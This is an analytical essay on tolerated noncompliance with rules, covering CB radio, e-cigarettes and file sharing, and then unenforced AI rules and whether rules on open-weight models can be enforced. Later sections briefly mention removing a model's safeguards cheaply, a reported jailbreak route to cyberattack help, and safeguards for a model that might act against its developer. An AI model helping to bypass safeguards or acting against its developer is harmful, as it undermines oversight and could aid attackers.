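Periods of tolerated noncompliance can end in at least five ways. Lawmakers may legalise the practice on conditions, or they may move the duty from individual users to a manufacturer or host. If a private owner holds the right to object, the owner may license the practice. The rule may also stay on the books unenforced, or the authority may end its tolerance with a crackdown. One case can show several of these outcomes, together or in turn. A pilot's certificate requirement replaced the drone ban, and an email replaced the encryption licence, while the law against file sharing stayed in place and companies built a legal market around it.

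| Outcome | Drones | Encryption | File sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legalised on conditions | Certified pilots may fly small drones for business within set limits | Authors may post public source code, at first only with an emailed notice | No |
| Duty moved to a chokepoint | Manufacturers build in Remote ID | No | Hosts remove copies when owners send notices |
| Private licensing | No | No | Licensed shops and streaming, Content ID |
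| Dead letter | No | No | Nearly, for harmless fan works |
| Crackdown | No | Warnings and an investigation, but no known prosecution | Mass lawsuits from 2003 to 2008 |

Private licensing followed only in the file-sharing case, because the FAA and the State Department were enforcing public rules and had no rights of their own to sell. None of the three cases produced a clear dead letter. Fan works come close, but their makers still depend on the studios' goodwill.

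Citizens band radio and e-cigarettes are useful checks on this pattern, because citizens band radio ended up almost completely legal and the outcome for e-cigarettes is still unsettled.

### Citizens band radio

Citizens band (CB) radio lets people talk over short distances with cheap equipment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) opened its modern form in 1958 for business calls, necessary personal messages and emergencies, and required users to hold a licence. In 1965 it banned idle conversation. According to GAO's *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), the FCC had trouble enforcing the new rules, and violations increased.

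In the first half of 1975, the number of CB radio licences rose from 1.1 million to 1.5 million, covering almost 6 million transmitters. Nobody had a reliable count of unlicensed users, but when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inspected trucks fitted with CB, nearly 57 percent of the operators had no licence. Truck drivers used the radios to warn one another about police radar and weighing stations. Users were supposed to announce an official call sign, but many went by names such as Silver Fox and Mule Skinner. The FCC cited people for failing to use their call signs more than for any other violation.

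The FCC had planned 13 travelling enforcement teams but could afford only four, and a team might take an hour to find one violator. Its penalties also gave people a reason to stay unlicensed. The FCC could fine only licence holders, and in the year to June 1974 it imposed 1,159 fines, roughly one for every thousand licences. It usually cut the fine for each violation from $100 to $25. Unlicensed operators normally got a warning letter. In Becker's terms, *F* was close to zero for them, so the main effect of buying a $20 licence was to expose the buyer to fines.

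In August 1975 the FCC removed idle conversation from its list of banned uses of CB radio, without adding it to the list of permitted ones. The agency said it would concentrate on violations such as excessive power, obscenity and malicious interference. It had already cut the licence fee to $4. Americans bought more CB radios in 1976 than in all the previous 28 years, and by 1977 they were using an estimated 20 million sets, according to a guide by AP (1977).

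The CB licence lasted several years longer. At the height of the craze the FCC processed a million applications a month, but by 1982 it was approving about 55,000 a month, all automatically. Congress noted that 2 million people, about 10 percent of CB operators, had no licence. It then passed *Public Law 97-259* (1982), which let the FCC stop issuing licences to individuals. According to the FCC's *Unauthorized Radio Operation*, CB users now have a blanket authorisation.

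If only a tenth of CB operators were unlicensed in 1982, mass violation cannot fully explain why the FCC dropped the licence. (The 57 percent figure covers only truck drivers, so it does not show that compliance had improved.) The FCC gave a licence to every applicant, so licensing did little except take up staff time. The ban on idle conversation is a better example of a rule that weakened because people kept breaking it.

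Some conditions on CB radio use survived, and the FCC enforces them. CommLawBlog reports that the FCC fined John Hays $15,000 for operating a CB radio without a licence, decades after it had stopped issuing licences. CB users are automatically licensed only if they follow rules that include a four-watt power limit, and Hays had used an illegal amplifier. Amplifiers had been a major source of television interference in the 1970s, so the FCC was still punishing a violation that harmed other people.

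Britain had more trouble getting users to accept its conditions. In May 1982 a minister told Parliament that the government had issued over 250,000 licences for a new CB service (Hansard, 1982). But the service did not cover AM sets, and people who kept using them were still interfering with the emergency services. The government planned further legislation, and had already made manufacturers and importers meet the same interference standards as users.

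### Flavoured and disposable e-cigarettes

A 2009 statute requires companies to get the FDA's authorisation to sell a new tobacco product in the United States. The FDA extended the requirement to e-cigarettes in 2016 but let products already on sale stay on the market for several years. By December 2025 it had authorised only 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavoured. The total had reached 45 by May 2026, according to Truth Initiative's *The majority of e-cigarettes on the market are illegal*.

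In April 2020 the FDA announced that it would concentrate enforcement on certain flavoured cartridges, because a survey had shown that teenagers overwhelmingly preferred cartridge-based products. Teenagers' use of flavoured disposables then increased. In 2025, 66.3 percent of the school students who vaped mostly used disposables and 12 percent mostly used pods or cartridges, according to the FDA's *Enforcement Priorities for Certain New Tobacco Products Marketed Without Premarket Authorization* (2026).

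The FDA's choice of target was only part of the reason. Some of the most popular products contained synthetic nicotine, which did not come under the FDA's jurisdiction until March 2022, according to a 2024 letter from Senator Durbin's office. Before then, their sellers were using a gap in the law, so this part of the market was not tolerated noncompliance. AP (2023) reported that more than 9,000 different devices were on sale by June 2023, nearly three times as many as in 2020, and that unauthorised disposables from China accounted for almost all of the growth.

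*Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) compared the FDA's list of authorised products with checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets and other chains. By value, 69.4 percent of e-cigarette sales were unauthorised. The figure was 97.6 percent for disposables and 100 percent for flavours other than tobacco and menthol, such as fruit and sweets. The data excluded vape shops and websites, which may sell even more illegal products. On the other hand, the study may have counted some authorised products as unauthorised because companies had relabelled them.

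Enforcement started late and stayed small relative to the e-cigarette market. The Justice Department took 88 actions in fiscal years 2022 to 2025, according to GAO's *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026), and 50 of these only added an online seller to a list of noncompliant businesses. Seizures were larger. HHS (2025), the federal health department, announced that officials had seized 4.7 million units worth $86.5 million in a Chicago operation. In May 2026, customs officials reported seizing more than 18 million units worth over $175 million, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *U.S. Government's Seizure of More than 18 million Illegal E-Cigarettes* (2026).

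British American Tobacco (BAT) estimates that Americans spend £7 billion a year on unauthorised devices, so even the larger haul was worth only about 2 percent of a year's illegal sales. AsiaOne's *Authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes in the US* (2026) reports that seizures and tariffs restricted supply in early 2025 but that imports then recovered. On 30 October 2026 officers raided a warehouse complex in Chino, California, and found 850,000 vapes and components, and packaging machinery. The raid gave the first evidence that major Chinese brands had moved some production to the United States. BAT still put the illegal share of US vape sales at around 70 percent. BAT and Altria, another tobacco company, also said enforcement was having an effect, and BAT's own sales had risen.

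While the seizures continued, the FDA loosened its policy for some sellers. In May 2026 it announced that it would generally not take action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches whose applications it had accepted for scientific review. Applications for flavours other than tobacco also had to contain the data needed to judge the product's effect on public health. The agency would still act against products that resembled toys or showed cartoon characters. It explained that it "lacks the resources to pursue enforcement against every product". It promised a public list of the products it would tolerate, but emphasised that they were still illegal and that a listing guaranteed nothing.

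Two days earlier, the FDA's website still denied that the agency had any broad policy of enforcement discretion, according to *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026), a post on the law-firm blog Regulatory Oversight. The post also predicts that some state attorneys general will keep trying to clear unauthorised products from shops. In July, paediatricians, health groups and parents sued the FDA, arguing that the policy let companies ignore the review that the statute requires, as Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance* reports. The American Thoracic Society's *ATS & CHEST File Joint Amicus Brief* announced support from two medical societies.

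By late 2026, e-cigarette companies with a suitable application were conditionally tolerated, while others faced a crackdown. The FDA had legalised a few fruit-flavoured products, although its own memo found them not significantly better than tobacco-flavoured ones for adult smokers, according to ABC News' *FDA's e-cigarette authorization* (2026). The FDA (2026) had also proposed a rule to help it identify illegal foreign products and hold their manufacturers accountable, which would put more of the burden on a chokepoint.

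### How tolerance builds support for a new rule

People who benefit from tolerance have something to lose if it ends. Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit* reports that the maker of Naked 100, a brand of flavoured e-liquid, asked to join a lawsuit on the FDA's side, telling the court that a reversal could push its products off shelves. A company that had never sold anything would have had a much weaker argument. Users gain a similar stake when they buy equipment or build a business around it. By the end of 1976, citizens band (CB) radio was a $3 billion craze, and more than 70 firms made or imported the radios.

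People who relied on the old rule may give up on it. GAO surveyed business users whose CB licences were about to expire and received 339 usable replies. Of those who answered the question on renewal, 31 percent did not intend to renew. Asked why users were leaving, 80 percent blamed channels crowded with hobby talk. The 1965 ban was meant partly to benefit these businesses, and each one that left was one fewer supporter of it. An agency that judges public opinion by the remaining users will therefore underestimate the harm done by tolerance.

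Officials can also learn from a period of tolerance which violations cause harm and write a narrower rule, but they have to collect that information and act on it. The FCC stopped policing conversation on CB radio and kept its limits on transmitter power. But it could not tell whether its enforcement teams had worked, because it judged them partly by counting violations on the Sunday evening after a visit, when people use CB differently than on weekdays. The FDA had good survey data on teenagers but did not formally withdraw its 2020 enforcement priorities on vaping until 2026, long after teenagers' habits had changed.

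Courts are less willing than legislatures to treat a common practice as lawful. American judges almost never strike down a statute for lack of enforcement, and the NTSB refused to conclude that regulations did not apply to model aircraft just because the FAA had been lenient towards them. An agency's pattern of decisions may still count against it. In August 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the FDA's repeated refusals to authorise flavoured e-cigarettes amounted to a rule, which the agency had to rethink or adopt properly. The vaping companies had objected that the FDA never asked for public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.

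Norms may change more than the law. CB users kept their invented names, and many people online now post first and wait to see whether a copyright owner objects. Conditional legalisation can also turn former violators into supporters of enforcement, because they have paid to meet the conditions. Once drone photographers got certificates, some reported competitors who had none, and tobacco companies with authorised e-cigarettes complain about the illegal ones.

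### Companies that plan to change the law

Some companies break or stretch a rule as part of a plan to change it. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for companies whose plans depend significantly on changing the law. Uber, for example, expanded in cities where its service was illegal or of doubtful legality, then called on its riders and drivers for support when officials tried to stop it. To sell cars directly to customers, Tesla had to fight state laws that protected dealers.

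In their account, such companies operate in legal grey areas, try to grow "too big to ban" and mobilise their users for political support. The strategy favours well-funded, well-connected startups that can expand quickly and appeal to a mass public. It works best against state and local laws, and when the company can fight in politics instead of in court.

Speed matters because once thousands of residents use a company's service, a city council can't act against the company without disappointing them too. Funding matters because the company may have to pay fines and run at a loss until then. A local target helps because the company can win in one city and use that success as an argument in the next.

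These conditions help explain why popularity was not enough for Napster and Grokster. Both had huge numbers of users, but they faced a federal statute and copyright owners who could sue them directly. Geek Bar, a Chinese brand of disposable vape, has become hugely popular in the United States without authorisation. Its products remain illegal, although its sales may make the ban hard to enforce.

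The theory fits encryption and drones less well. Zimmermann's rush to spread PGP resembles the strategy of growing too big to ban, but he gave the program away and had no investors. Most drone photographers wanted to sell pictures. They benefited from pressure on the FAA, which trade associations and larger companies were better able to apply.

People disagree about whether this kind of lawbreaking is good for democracy. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that it offers overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback, and legislators can learn things from a service people have tried that they can't learn from a lobbyist's promise. But the feedback comes mainly from customers. The people who are harmed, such as residents of a street with more traffic, have no app through which to organise, and may not know that a company's rule-breaking is harming them.

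### Would the law have changed anyway?

Drones and encryption became well-known examples of tolerance partly because their rules changed. People rarely write about tolerated violations that changed no rules, although these are common. Police have mostly let drivers slightly exceed speed limits for decades, and the limits remain. Many street vendors in Latin America have also worked for years without gaining a legal right to the spot where they sell. Dead letters are probably more common than the table suggests, because less is written about them.

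Even a fair sample could mislead, because a fall in price may cause both the violations and the reform. Suppose cheap new products have made 100 of 200 rules easy to break. People widely violate 80 of those 100 rules, and lawmakers eventually relax 60 percent of the 100, at the same rate whether or not people broke them. People widely violate only 10 of the other 100 rules, and lawmakers relax 10 percent of that 100, again at the same rate whether or not people broke them.

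| | Rules | Relaxed | Share relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violation | 90 | 49 | 54% |
| No mass violation | 110 | 21 | 19% |

In this example, mass violation has no effect on the chance of reform, although it seems to nearly triple it. Among the rules that cheap products made easy to break, lawmakers relaxed 48 of the 80 with mass violation and 12 of the 20 without, which is 60 percent in both groups. Someone who studied only the 70 relaxed rules would find mass violation in 49 of them and might wrongly conclude that it causes reform.

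Lobbying can also obscure why a regulator changed its policy. AP's *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026) reports that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the May policy only the night before its publication. The policy followed months of complaints about the FDA's commissioner from industry lobbyists close to the White House. This looks more like a response to political pressure than to a market the agency could not control. The two are hard to separate, though, because years of tolerated sales helped pay for some of the lobbying, and the size of the illegal market made the FDA's claim of limited resources believable.

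The FDA's policy suits companies that can afford to deal with regulators better than it suits the most successful violators. The agency protected products with a substantial application on file, and it has named Geek Bar among the brands that are illegal to import or sell. If it had been accepting what people already bought, it would have protected the best-selling disposables.

Dates can help rule out some explanations for a rule change. The FAA, for instance, was interested in lighter drone rules before most of the violations occurred. The FCC dropped its ban on idle conversation on CB radio in 1975, while violations were rampant, but kept the licence requirement until 1982, after the craze had passed. Tolerance is therefore a more plausible cause of the first change than of the second.

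A better test would start with rules instead of reforms. Researchers could list every rule that an agency described as widely violated in a given year, then follow them all for two decades, including those that never changed. For comparison, they would also need to follow similar rules that people mostly obeyed. They could record the price of the relevant product and the industry's lobbying spending for each rule, and compare rules for which these were similar.

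Comparing places would provide stronger evidence. Vapes cost much the same across the United States, but some states clear them from shops and others do not. If tolerance builds support for legalisation, the lenient states should relax their laws sooner. But a state may be strict because its voters already dislike vaping, so the most informative differences in enforcement are those unrelated to public opinion. The FCC lacked money for nine of its 13 planned teams, which may have left some regions unpatrolled for budgetary reasons alone. In February 2025 the Attorney General told the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives to move staff and money from tobacco to other work, which may have weakened enforcement more in places that had relied on its agents.

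## Which AI rules have already gone unenforced?

At least three AI laws have gone a year or more with little or no enforcement. New York City barely policed its law on hiring algorithms. The US Commerce Department announced it would not enforce an export rule on AI chips and models. The European Union's duties on AI developers applied for a year before its regulator could enforce them. In California, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking a new safety law. Not all of this is tolerated noncompliance, since the authorities held back for different reasons and some of the EU's duties do not apply yet.

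| Rule | What happened | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Very little enforcement from July 2023 to at least June 2025 | Weak capacity, and little effort to find violations |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | No enforcement from May 2025 until its repeal in November 2026 | Declared non-enforcement policy |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | No enforcement powers from August 2025 to August 2026 | Grace period |
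| EU duties on high-risk systems | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 | None, because the duties do not bind yet |
| California's SB 53 | A public accusation in February 2026 | Unclear |

### New York's law on hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, if the employer gives the result more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule human judgment. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, post a summary of the results online, and tell applicants about the tool. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection twice postponed the start of enforcement, from January 2023 to 5 July.

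The auditor's main measure is the impact ratio:

*impact ratio* = *selection rate of a group* / *selection rate of the group selected most often*

If a tool passes 30 percent of men and 21 percent of women, the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is 0.7. US employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can comply by publishing it. But a rejected applicant could then use the figure in a discrimination lawsuit.

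For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers trained 155 Cornell students to look for audits and notices as a job applicant would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most came from a list of companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs. The researchers then verified what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask about any audits or notices the students had missed.

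Employers in the sample had posted 18 audits and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

The researchers warn against reading these numbers as mass violation. An employer that posted nothing might not use hiring software, might send its notices by email, or might use the software in a way the law does not cover. Suppose two companies buy the same tool, and one gives its score more weight than any other factor while the other weighs it equally with an interview. Only the first needs an audit, and outsiders cannot tell which company is which. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot distinguish a violator from a company outside the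 law's scope.

Some employers probably broke the law. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of that level. Some also said that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then declined to post the audits. A single violation lasting all year would cost an employer at most $547,500, and a discrimination case could cost far more. If the chance of a fine were 1 percent, the expected cost of hiding a bad result would be at most $5,475 a year.

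The department relied on complaints to find violators, which was a poor fit for this law because applicants who receive no notice usually don't know that software was involved and so have no reason to complain. When *Null Compliance* was published, the researchers knew of no complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and that 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.

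City officials had seen those audits and missed most of what was wrong with them, so the failure reflected weak capacity more than deliberate tolerance. But a lack of money cannot fully explain it, because the department had a workbook for such reviews and did not use it or consult the city's own technology office.

The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has also gained money and staff, and has become generally more aggressive under Sam Levine, who became commissioner in early 2026. Hiring software is only one part of its work, so it is too early to say whether employers who ignored Local Law 144 now face a greater risk.

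### The export rule that Commerce never enforced

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before President Joe Biden left office. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced closed models, meaning models whose weights are not released to the public. Companies had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025.

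On 13 May, under President Donald Trump, the department said in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It planned to repeal the rule formally and replace it. In the web version of the press release, the department said it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it said it had "initiated" one. BIS sent a rule to the White House for review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), and the Diffusion Rule remained law.

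Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO, Congress's auditor, whether the repeal announced in the press release was a rule. The question mattered because the Congressional Review Act requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect, and lets Congress reject the rule by a special procedure. Commerce replied that it had only told the public how it would use its enforcement discretion.

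GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, rejected that argument. The repeal was still only a plan, but the non-enforcement policy was already final. It applied to everyone the Diffusion Rule covered and suspended their licensing duties in practice. The department was therefore supposed to submit the policy to Congress but had not.

GAO contrasted the policy with the Education Department's treatment of student loans. When large numbers of borrowers had to resume payments, the department gave them a 12-month "on-ramp" during which it would not treat those who missed payments as in default. Payments were still due and interest still accrued, so only the timing of the penalties changed. GAO did not require the department to submit this grace period to Congress. If Commerce had simply opened no cases, GAO would have had no announcement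 to review.

The decision did not make Commerce enforce the rule, but it drew attention to the risk for companies that had relied on the press release. The law firm Pillsbury pointed out that the government has five years to act on an export violation. Companies could argue that they had trusted an official statement, but could not be sure a later administration would accept that argument.

The policy also caused confusion about an older control. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in Macau, China or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to their subsidiaries anywhere. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement into its new worldwide licensing system. When Commerce stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not tell whether the 2023 requirement had lapsed too. BIS did not confirm that it still applied until 31 May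 2026, more than a year later, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. In the meantime, an exporter who assumed the requirement had lapsed could have broken a rule that BIS meant to enforce.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 18 months after the press release. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the document that repealed it, states that the rule "has never been enforced". The repeal removed the control on model weights but kept a few parts of the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

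The same document added new controls on data centres that serve Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster notes that it also contains "contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier projects of this kind. Some operators may therefore have to defend arrangements they had considered lawful.

No one has published a count of the exports that would have needed a licence under the Diffusion Rule during those 18 months, so it is unclear how common violations were. Commerce had little reason to track them because it had promised to ignore them.

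### Europe's first year

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Developers must document their models and publish a summary of the training data, among other things, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

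EU legislators wrote this grace period into the Act, so companies knew from the start when it would end. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises the models, added some leniency of its own. It said that during the first year it would treat companies that signed a voluntary code of practice as acting in good faith, even if they did not immediately meet every commitment. The office had about 125 staff in 2025, by the Commission's count, and many of them worked on matters other than supervision.

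In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler calls the AI Office's approach before August 2026 "very cooperative". His firm represents model developers under the Act, so he saw the supervision first-hand, but he also has a commercial reason to stress how demanding the next phase will be.

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler reports that the office now expected developers to have worked out which duties applied to their models, drafted the necessary documents, appointed a representative, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

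The AI Office can learn much more by requesting information than New York's officials could from complaints and published audits. A developer that has published nothing still has to answer, and the Commission can fine it for a misleading reply. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. But a request for information is only an early step toward a penalty, and letters from the FAA and the State Department did little to stop drones or encryption.

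The Act's duties on high-risk systems, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit and education, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU postponed them to December 2027, largely because the technical standards that companies needed were late. A company that ignores these duties today breaks no rule, so the delay is neither a grace period nor tolerated noncompliance. The result for job applicants is much the same, though, because employers in Europe can keep using hiring software for another 16 months without meeting the new requirements.

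### The accusation against OpenAI in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards for such a model, in case it acted against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released it without them. OpenAI told Fortune that it had complied. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work on its own for long periods. The Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

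SB 53 largely lets companies write the rules they must follow, so a violation is hard to prove when a company's framework is vague. Employers in New York have a similar advantage because they decide for themselves whether their software falls under Local Law 144. If the state does nothing, the Midas Project cannot sue OpenAI under SB 53. Unless the Attorney General announces a decision, outsiders cannot tell whether the office is tolerating a breach, is still investigating, or has concluded there was none.

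### Did leniency help firms comply or teach them to wait?

New York City has the best data on unenforced AI rules, though they are thin. A month after the city's law on AI hiring tools (Local Law 144) took effect, *Null Compliance* found 19 audits, five of them from software vendors that the law does not cover. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 audit reports. As of that September, the city had brought no enforcement actions, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). More audits therefore appeared without anyone being fined. But the two searches used different methods, and an employer that posts an audit every year may account for more than one report. Even 44 is a small number for a city with so many large employers.

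Columbia News Service also found that some employers had stopped using hiring software altogether because of the law. *Null Compliance* reports that one employer said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. As with the drone ban, an unenforced rule changed the behaviour of cautious companies. It probably had less effect on employers whose tools were biased, since they had the most to lose by publishing an audit.

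There are no public figures on how many developers met their European duties during the grace period. Their answers to the August requests should show the AI Office which developers used the year to prepare. Even if most did, it would be hard to attribute that to the leniency, because large developers also wanted to keep their European customers and knew exactly when enforcement would begin.

The Diffusion Rule and the EU's high-risk duties gave companies a reason to wait. A chip exporter that spent the spring of 2025 preparing for the Diffusion Rule saw Commerce abandon it two days before the deadline, while a competitor that had done nothing saved the expense. Suppose it costs a company 100 to prepare for a new rule on time. If it waits and the deadline holds, it pays 130, because of rushed work and possible fines. If it waits and the deadline slips, it pays only 60, because standards and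 cheaper tools have arrived in the meantime. When the chance of a delay is *q*, the expected cost of waiting is:

130 × (1 − *q*) + 60 × *q* = 130 − 70*q*

Waiting is cheaper than preparing once *q* is above 3/7, or about 43 percent. A company that puts the chance of a delay at 20 percent expects to pay 116 if it waits, so it prepares. If a few postponements elsewhere raise its estimate to 50 percent, its expected cost of waiting falls to 95, and it stops preparing. Postponing one rule, even for good reasons, can therefore make companies less likely to prepare for the next. Whether AI companies have reacted this way is unknown, because no one has published data on their compliance spending before and after these delays.

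New York could provide a better test. *Null Compliance* has a public archive, so someone could check the same 391 employers again once the city starts to impose fines. If many more of them post audits, that would suggest some had been waiting for enforcement. The second check would still not show how many were breaking the law in 2023, unless the city also required employers to disclose which hiring tools they use and how much weight they give those tools.

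## Can rules on open-weight models be enforced?

A government can enforce rules on an AI model fairly easily while one company keeps the weights on its own servers. Once the company publishes the weights, the government can still act against firms that host the model or use it openly, but it cannot reach every copy. In June 2026, the United States restricted two models that Anthropic runs on its own servers, and the company withdrew both worldwide. The following month, American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. Moonshot published the weights on schedule anyway.

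### Whom a government can reach

| Stage | Who acts | Whom the US government can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A few developers with large data centres | American developers, and foreign ones only through their suppliers |
| Release | The developer | American developers, before they publish |
| Hosting | Sites that offer the files, and cloud companies that run the model | Hosts that do business in the United States |
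| Copying | Anyone | Almost nobody |
| Modification | Anyone with the skill and hardware | Companies that sell the result under their own name |
| Use | Businesses, public bodies, individuals, criminals | Its own agencies, regulated firms and companies that disclose what they run |

Few developers can train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), but predicting which ones is hard. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that Moonshot had roughly 300 employees when it launched K3. About a week before the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs lacked the computing power to reach the frontier. Early assessments put K3 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.8, but behind the best American models.

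A law could require developers to test a model before releasing it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release such models, and proposed tying how openly a model is released to its assessed risk. An export licence requirement would amount to a ban for developers who want to let anyone download a model. An article in Just Security points out that they would have to check who their customers were, which would destroy open access.

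The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot from releasing K3, although the US government could not. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service in mid-July and published the weights on 27 July, so Beijing had more than a week to intervene. China already makes developers pass a security assessment and file their models with a regulator before offering them to the public. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) counts more than 700 such filings by the end of 2025. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Beijing was also considering export restrictions on open weights.

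Nobody can recall a model's weights after publication. Users can also remove the developer's safeguards for a few thousand dollars in computing, according to a 2026 report on Chinese models by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. By contrast, a company that hosts its own model can repair a faulty safeguard, close a customer's account or withdraw the model.

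Other companies may also host an open-weight model, either by offering the files for download or by running the model on their own machines and selling access, as cloud companies do. The best-known download site is Hugging Face, an American company. With a suitable law, the US government could order American hosts to remove a model, much as copyright owners do with takedown notices. People who had already downloaded the files would still have them, and foreign sites could keep offering them.

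Even a very large model is easy to copy. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits each. A one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer that in about three hours.

A modified model is hard to trace. The House committee compares Chinese models with DJI's drones and Huawei's telecoms equipment. Congress set up a $5 billion programme to remove the Huawei equipment from American networks. Inspectors can find a radio on a tower, but someone who downloads a model can adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without saying where it came from.

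A company that runs a model on its own hardware doesn't have to send its data to anyone. Businesses value this privacy, but it often keeps regulators from seeing which model they use. The House committee investigated for seven months and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. It concluded that American companies already used Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use was hard to track. An agency that relied on complaints, as New York City's did with hiring software, would probably learn even less.

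### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This included foreigners living in the United States, as Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The department cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards meant to stop the models from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

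Graylin and Rosenwasser call the June order the first time the United States applied export controls to an AI model. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered the weights of some closed models, but the Commerce Department never enforced it. The June order took effect through a single company, so the government did not need to find or deter individual users.

The order's effects also went much further than its terms required. Americans lost access although the order did not restrict them. Anthropic's foreign engineers would have needed licences to use the models they worked on. Graylin and Rosenwasser estimate that up to 70 percent of technical staff at leading American labs are foreign-born, though that figure includes people who have since become citizens.

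The legal basis was doubtful as well. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers, and a customer abroad received only the model's answers, so it is not obvious that anything was exported. Prosecutors in the Zimmermann investigation had been similarly unsure whether posting a program on an American computer was an export. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days, so a court had little time to settle the question. *Anthropic's Fable model is back* (Kahn, 2026) called American AI policy "still a mess".

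On 13 June, the day after the order, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2. Z.ai used the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell a work with few conditions, and advertised access without borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe both releases as responses to American policy. Nobody can train a model like GLM-5.2 overnight, so the order could have affected only when it was released and how it was advertised. Customers who had lost access to Fable still had an alternative that no government could withdraw.

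Many developers had already switched to Chinese open-weight models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that these models accounted for less than 2 percent of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter offers many companies' models, and its figures leave out people who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The increase began long before June, and low prices explain it better than the order does.

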